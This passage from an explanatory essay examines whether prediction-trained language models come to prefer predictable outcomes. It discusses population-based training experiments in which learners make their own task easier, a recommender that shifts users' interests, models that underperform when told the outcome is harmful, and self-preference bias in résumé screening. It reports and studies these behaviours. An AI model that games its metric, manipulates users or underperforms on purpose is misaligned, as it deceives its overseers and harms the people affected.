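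In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other would be exactly zero at the next step and so perfectly predictable. Doing this raised the learner's error now and lowered it later. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to make their own task easier, because selection favors low error regardless of how a learner achieves it. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

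A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation, in which the learner played against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives a learner half a point more in the current round. But a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set up the learners to maximize only the current reward, so they should have defected. Those with population-based training often cooperated instead.

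Some learners with no second layer of training also kept cooperating. In three of five runs, a learner using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, went on cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates right after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so its estimate for cooperation is too high. The researchers had designed the learner to ignore future rewards, but the effect of its past behavior still influenced its estimates.

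A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a weak learner can't exploit this kind of incentive. The researchers built the feedback into the simulation, so the results don't measure how large the effect would be on a real website.

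They also tried to fix the problem by repeatedly swapping learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes its environment easier, another benefits. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

For language models, these results suggest examining how developers choose between models as well as the loss. Choosing the model with the lowest loss on a fixed set of test documents does not reward influence over the text being predicted, because no candidate can change the documents. If developers instead chose the model that best predicts its own users' next messages, a model that steered its users toward routine requests would have an advantage, even if every candidate had trained only on prediction.

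### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to supply the missing term. The model tries various outputs, and training makes those that led to high rewards more likely, regardless of how they did so. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) contrasts ordinary pretraining, which uses "passive data" collected from the internet, with reinforcement learning, where the reward can depend on what the model itself has written. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster trained with common reinforcement learning methods would go back to seeking the best score, including by influencing the event it is predicting.

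Reinforcement learning favors whatever the developer rewards, so it doesn't generally make models prefer predictable outcomes. A reward for solving math problems, for example, trains the model to solve them and doesn't depend on how predictable the world is. Creating the preference in the bank example requires three conditions: the reward measures the accuracy of predictions, the predictions can affect the events, and the resulting gains in accuracy count in training. A developer who rewards forecasts of events that have already happened meets only the first condition, because those outcomes are already fixed, like the text in a corpus. Rewarding forecasts that people read and act on before the event could meet all three.

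A preference for predictable *text* is easier to create by accident. If the reward includes the average predictability of a whole answer, the model can get a higher reward by opening with a sentence that makes the rest easy to predict. The influence term applies again because the early tokens affect the later ones, but this influence is limited to the answer itself.

### Is a predictor secretly maximizing a reward?

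Another argument for "yes" relies on a 2025 proof, described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward function. If prediction training produces a reward maximizer, the fixed-text argument may be incomplete.

The proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to a reward that would explain it. It treats writing as a series of decisions in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. It also assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. Just before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. The proof interprets the logit as the total future value of choosing that token, written Q. The value of a situation, V, combines the values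 of all the available tokens:

V(text so far) = ln Σ exp(Q of each possible next token)

The usual formula for turning logits into probabilities then becomes:

ln(probability of token) = Q(token) − V(text before it)

The reward for a token is its total value minus the value of the situation it leads to:

reward(token) = Q(token) − V(text after it)

Substituting one formula into the other gives:

reward(token) = ln(probability of token) + V(text before it) − V(text after it)

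When we add up the rewards for a whole text, nearly all the V terms cancel, because the situation after one token is the situation before the next. If a finished text has no further value, only the V of the prompt remains:

total reward = ln(probability of whole text) + V(prompt)

For example, suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and that V is 3 for the prompt and 2 after the first token. The rewards are −0.69 + 3 − 2 = 0.31 and −1.39 + 2 − 0 = 0.61. They add up to 0.92, which is the answer's log-probability, −2.08, plus the prompt's V, 3. The prompt's V is the same for every possible answer, so the total reward ranks answers exactly as their probabilities do. The rewards for single tokens are less meaningful, because adding the same number to every logit at one position shifts reward from one token to its neighbor without changing the model's predictions.

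This reward depends only on text, because the situations in the proof are strings of tokens and each action only adds one token to the string. A bank run or a sold-out concert can earn reward only as words in that text. A high total reward means that the text is likely under the model, which we already knew from the model's probabilities.

The model doesn't seek out the most rewarding text, either. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. Leaving out the constant, their rewards are −0.36 and −1.20. An ordinary reward maximizer would always write A. The kind of maximizer in the proof also gets a bonus for variety, equal to the entropy of its choices:

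objective = average reward + entropy

Always writing A has an average reward of −0.36 and an entropy of 0, for a total of −0.36. Writing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has an average reward of −0.61 and an entropy of 0.61, for a total of 0. No other mixture scores higher, so the best strategy is to match the probabilities the model already had.

The training loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If A follows a prompt in 70% of the training examples and B follows it in the other 30%, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss whenever B followed.

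A weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time fits the same description. If we assign a reward of ln 0.7 to heads and ln 0.3 to tails and add the bonus for variety, the coin behaves optimally, but this is not evidence that it prefers heads. Likewise, a reward can summarize a model's predictions even if the model doesn't compare possible futures and pick the one with the highest reward.

The connection can still be useful for training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build new methods for fine-tuning language models, and shows that one form of inverse reinforcement learning amounts to ordinary prediction training with an extra term. But a developer who uses the recovered reward for further reinforcement learning changes the model, sharpening its probabilities as typicality bias does. If the penalty for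 moving away from the original model has a strength of 1, the probabilities of answers A and B go from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.84 and 0.16. The added reinforcement learning makes the new model favor likely text in a way that the original predictor didn't, though it still favors a kind of text rather than an outcome.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about living things. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms act in ways that keep their sensory surprise low. The standard objection is that an animal could then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal that evolved to expect food, warmth and company would find an empty room more surprising as it got hungrier.

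This reply works less well for a language model that acted to reduce its own surprise. A page containing a single repeated word is unusual, so its opening may be very surprising to the model, but once the pattern is clear, each repetition is easy to predict. If the opening has a surprisal of 15 nats and each of the next thousand tokens has a surprisal of 0.01, the average is about 0.025 nats per token, far below that of ordinary prose. A text predictor that really did choose its outputs to minimize long-run surprise could therefore treat repeated text as a dark room and stay there indefinitely, since it has no hunger to make it leave.

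The free-energy principle is a theory about creatures, such as animals, whose actions constantly affect what they sense next, so the influence term is always present. A model in pretraining doesn't choose what it reads, so it can't switch to text that is easier to predict.

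## What do biased judgments show about preferences over outcomes?

Ordinary pretraining never rewards a model for making the world easier to predict, but a model could still pick up a preference for predictable outcomes by accident. The biases of judges might seem to be evidence that this has happened. The argument goes like this:

1. Prediction training favors likely text.
2. Models used as judges overrate likely text.
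3. So prediction training made predictability something the model wants.
4. So the model will favor predictable outcomes when it can affect them.

### From likely text to predictable outcomes

Prediction training raises the probability that a model gives to whatever text it reads, including typos, bad poems and surprising news. It doesn't reward the model for approving of a text or choosing it over another. Similarly, a weather forecaster who is paid for accuracy learns to predict sunshine without learning to like it. The claim that prediction training makes models prefer likely text therefore needs evidence that learning to predict a text leads a model to approve of it.

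Some judges do overrate likely text, although they may be responding to its style or length.

The evidence that prediction training makes models favor predictable text is weak, since only one of the two base models that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested leaned toward predictable stories, and only slightly. Even strong evidence of this kind wouldn't show that models want predictability. If they do, the preference should also affect what they do outside grading, for example by making them work harder or give something up to get a predictable result.

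Even if a model does prefer predictable text, it might not prefer predictable events. "The lottery winner burst into tears" is a predictable sentence, but winning the lottery is very unlikely. A detailed account of an ordinary bus ride can be hard to predict word by word. A model that preferred predictable sentences could therefore favor the unlikely event.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes both prediction and goal-seeking in terms of surprise, which helps to show what is missing from the argument:

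predictor: adjust s to lower the average of −ln s(x)

agent with a goal: choose actions to lower the average of −ln g(x)

For the predictor, x is a piece of human writing and s is the model's prediction. For the agent, x is what it expects to observe, and g is a distribution that gives high probability to what it wants to observe. This is only one part of the agent's full score. For example, a creature whose goal is a body temperature of 37°C puts on a coat when it gets cold.

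Suppose a creature is 95% sure that it will get cold without a coat. Getting cold then has a surprise of only 0.05 nats under its prediction. But if its goal gives being cold a probability of 1%, the surprise under that goal is 4.6 nats, so the creature has a reason to act. A language model would prefer predictable outcomes if it used its own predictions as its goal and chose its outputs to match. Having the model grade finished texts can't show whether it does this.

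### A verdict is also a prediction

The main objection to treating a model's verdicts as preferences is that a verdict is a predicted token. The model may be predicting what a good judge would say, regardless of any preferences it might have.

Suppose critics in the training data praised the smoother of two passages 70% of the time. A model that learned this could predict a 70% chance that a person would prefer the smoother passage, without liking it. If the people in a study preferred it only 60% of the time, the model's prediction would be 10 percentage points too high. This error would look like a taste for smooth writing even though it came from a bad forecast of what those people prefer.

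Researchers could test whether a model is predicting someone else's verdict or expressing its own preference by changing whose verdict the prompt asks for. If the model is predicting a verdict, its answer should change when the prompt describes a critic who hates clichés. If it has its own preference, some of that preference should remain whichever critic the prompt describes.

A common reply is that a stable pattern of choices is a preference in the economic sense. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out the standard conditions. For any two outcomes, the chooser must prefer one or be indifferent, and its preferences must not go in circles, as they would if it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When these conditions hold, we can give each outcome a number, called its *utility*, so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The definition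 doesn't depend on how the chooser makes its decisions, so a judge that reliably picks predictable text has a preference in this sense even if it is only forecasting.

The reply also includes the practical point that if a model predicts what an ambitious agent would do next and a computer carries out each prediction, the results could be as harmful as if the model had ambitions of its own.

Choices reveal preferences only among the options offered, and a model acting as a judge chooses between two verdicts about finished texts. It may favor low-perplexity text in its verdicts without preferring predictable outcomes. To test for that preference, researchers have to give the model a choice between outcomes.

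### The predictor or the assistant character

If a model does have such a preference, it could belong to the system that predicts text or to the character that system plays. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe a range of possible answers to whether the Assistant is the source of all the goal-directed behavior users see.

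In the "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. In the "operating system" view, at the other extreme, the model only simulates characters, and any goals belong to them. Post-training might also create something in between, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. That mechanism could pursue a goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters had that goal.

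On the operating system view, a judge that overrates predictable text is either playing a character with that taste or playing a good critic badly, so the bias should change with the character. On the shoggoth view, the predictor itself could have the taste, so the bias might appear whichever character the model plays. The argument from prediction training depends on something like the shoggoth view being true, including for base models.

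Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a preference affected a model's predictions. The prompt was a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The model would have to calculate a probability involving dice if the coin landed heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the prompt, which used five tasks the model liked and five it disliked, with each task assigned to both sides of the coin. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

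This is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model is only a predictor, because the result of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on which task the model likes. The effect also appeared in the user's message, where the model wasn't writing as the Assistant. The underlying model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The model may also give other characters some of the Assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which view is right.

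The comparison with the base model matters most for the argument about predictability, because the preference appeared only after post-training and concerned the content of the tasks. Heads and tails are equally predictable, so the experiment doesn't test for a preference for predictable outcomes.

A model's familiarity with its own text also depends partly on which character it plays, though its preference for that text may not. G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write as one of eight characters and then read the text as the same character or a different one. It was less uncertain about the next token when the characters matched, and least uncertain when both were the default assistant. In OLMo-3, the gap in uncertainty between its own text and other models' text first appeared after training on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Training on ranked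 pairs extended the gap to text outside that part.

### When models choose between states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about outcomes directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², because the same model may answer differently on different occasions:

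P(choose x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns its input into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18 each, the input is (1.0 − 0.4) / √(0.18 + 0.18) = 1, and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also rated a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

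However, coherent answers could come from forecasting. A good pollster could predict how a typical voter would rank 500 outcomes, and the predicted ranking would contain few circular preferences. More capable models may simply be better at predicting what a consistent person or assistant would choose.

The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues describe also aren't about predictability. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their pretraining data overlaps. If so, pretraining would give models preferences over outcomes through what people wrote in the data. That wouldn't show that learning to predict text makes a model prefer a predictable world.

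Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect what they do in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five leading models compare 72 entities that could receive donations, and asked the models in separate conversations which of two entities a user should support. The two tasks produced very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they preferred less.

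This is good evidence that the preferences are stable, but asking which entity a model prefers is very similar to asking which one a user should support. A model could give matching answers to both questions from the same learned associations, without trying to get money to anyone.

Slama and colleagues therefore tested performance on tasks where the preferred answer wasn't part of the question. Models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they liked, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. In one of the models with a positive effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, no model showed a significant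 effect, though the test was too small to detect a weak one.

They think the results probably reflect associations learned in training more than the deliberate pursuit of a goal. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may make them try hard no matter who benefits, which would hide a real preference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the second possibility with writing tasks on which models could do better if they tried. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Three other models compared the results without knowing what was at stake. Work done for an outcome the writer had ranked highly won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models to try their hardest raised the win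 rate to 76.8%, so the writers had room to improve and the graders could detect the improvement.

When the prompt promised a harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons, the models wrote worse than when it promised nothing, and their work won only 40.5% of the time. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but this result suggests that disbelief isn't the full explanation. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, adds that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing. So the models responded to some consequences, but these were of a kind that developers probably train them to avoid.

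*Value Leakage* (2026) found a larger role for preferences. Models were given an agentic task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than accuracy, because a model can give up early without making more mistakes on the parts it does.

Researchers can also look for preferences inside the model, but a signal that predicts the model's choices may only represent what the options are, not how much the model likes them. If a model likes math problems, a signal that only identifies math problems will predict its choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes checking whether the signal follows the model's preferences when a change of context makes the model favor different tasks.

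None of these results isolates the effect of prediction training. The models in both experiments on task performance had gone through post-training, which can create preferences, suppress them, or change how a model reports them.

### Changing the world without aiming to

A judge's bias can affect the world even if the judge has no preferences over outcomes. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied self-preference bias with 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common. Several models rewrote the résumés and then compared their own versions with the originals. After controls for quality, the major models had self-preference scores between 67% and 82%.

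The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The simulations don't show how often real employers reject people for this reason.

Much of this may be a preference for model-written text in general, as in the product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues studied. GPT-4o strongly favored its own résumés over human ones but didn't consistently favor them over other models' résumés. DeepSeek-V3, however, favored its own résumés over both Llama 3.3 70B's and GPT-4o's. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own résumés over human ones by 17% to 63%.

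If model-written résumés keep winning, more applicants will use models, and Xu, Li and Jiang warn that one style could become locked in. The pool of résumés would then probably become easier for the screening model to predict. A model that preferred predictable outcomes would try to bring this about, but a screener could also cause it just by favoring model-written résumés each time it compares two documents. Researchers could test which explanation is right by arranging for the shortlisting of polished résumés to make future résumés less predictable. A screener that preferred a predictable pool would then stop shortlisting them, while one that was merely biased would continue.

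The same thing can happen when developers use verdicts to choose training data. Suppose half of a model's answers are predictable, half are unusual, and both kinds are equally good. A biased judge keeps 60% of the predictable answers and 40% of the unusual ones, and the developer trains the next model on what is left. If that model copies the new mix, 60% of its answers will be predictable. The share will rise to 69% after a second round with the same judge and 77% after a third.

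The judge's bias stays the same throughout, so the writing can become steadily more predictable even if post-training doesn't change judges' preferences. This can happen even if the judge has no information that its verdicts will be used for training. In real training, developers also select for correctness and mix in other data, which could slow or stop the drift.

### A test of preferences for predictable outcomes

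A better test would separate how predictable an option's wording is from how predictable its consequences are. For example, a model could choose between opening a blue folder and a green one. The two options would have the same length and perplexity, so a bias toward predictable wording couldn't affect the choice. One folder would always contain reports in a fixed format, and the other would contain the same facts in varied wording. The model would first see the results of many earlier choices, so it could learn what each folder contains. Those choices should be random, because a base model might otherwise continue a pattern in them. Researchers would also switch the colors and the order of the options between runs.

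The predictable folder should sometimes cost the model something, such as points in a task it has to complete. Researchers could then fit this equation to its choices between options X and Y:

log odds of choosing X = a + b × (surprise after Y − surprise after X) − c × (cost of X − cost of Y)

Here a is any remaining lean toward X, b is the effect of more predictable consequences, and c is the effect of cost. If c is positive, the model will give up b/c points to make the text that follows one nat per token less surprising. If b is 0.6 and c is 0.2, that is three points. If b is zero, the model doesn't favor predictable consequences, even if it overrates predictable essays.

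Running the test on a base model and on the assistant built from it would show when the preference appears:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both give up points for predictable consequences | The preference was there before post-training |
| Only the assistant does | Post-training created it |
| Neither does, but both overrate predictable text when grading | The bias affects verdicts, not choices between outcomes |

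Even if a base model gave a positive result, it may be predicting what a cautious person would do. Researchers could repeat the test with a prompt that describes the chooser as bored and eager for surprises. If the preference reversed, it would be the character's rather than the model's. They could also send the folder's contents to someone else, to check whether the model favors predictable events or only predictable text in its own context. Text is only one kind of outcome, so another version could have the model choose between a machine that behaves regularly and one that behaves randomly, with equal payoffs.

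No published study appears to have run this test. The coin experiment by Marks and colleagues compares a base model with its assistant, but the two results are equally predictable and the model gives up nothing by choosing either one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes close in another way, because the 20 models tested had to start work on whatever task they chose, but it had no base models for comparison.

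In one experiment by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, models chose between doing a task with a certain number of items and doing it with twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Each number determines the correct Roman numeral, so a model that preferred its upcoming text to be predictable should have been willing to do more conversions. However, the researchers didn't measure perplexity, and a dislike of tedious work could outweigh a weak preference for predictability.

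Another of their results seems to point the other way. They let the models write about anything, then had a model create questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of real question from the website Quora. A model might choose them because they lead to text it was already likely to write. But the model writes the answer to whichever question it picks, so the text it reads will be fairly predictable to it in either case. Most of the created questions also invited reflection on abstract topics, so the models may have chosen them for their subject.
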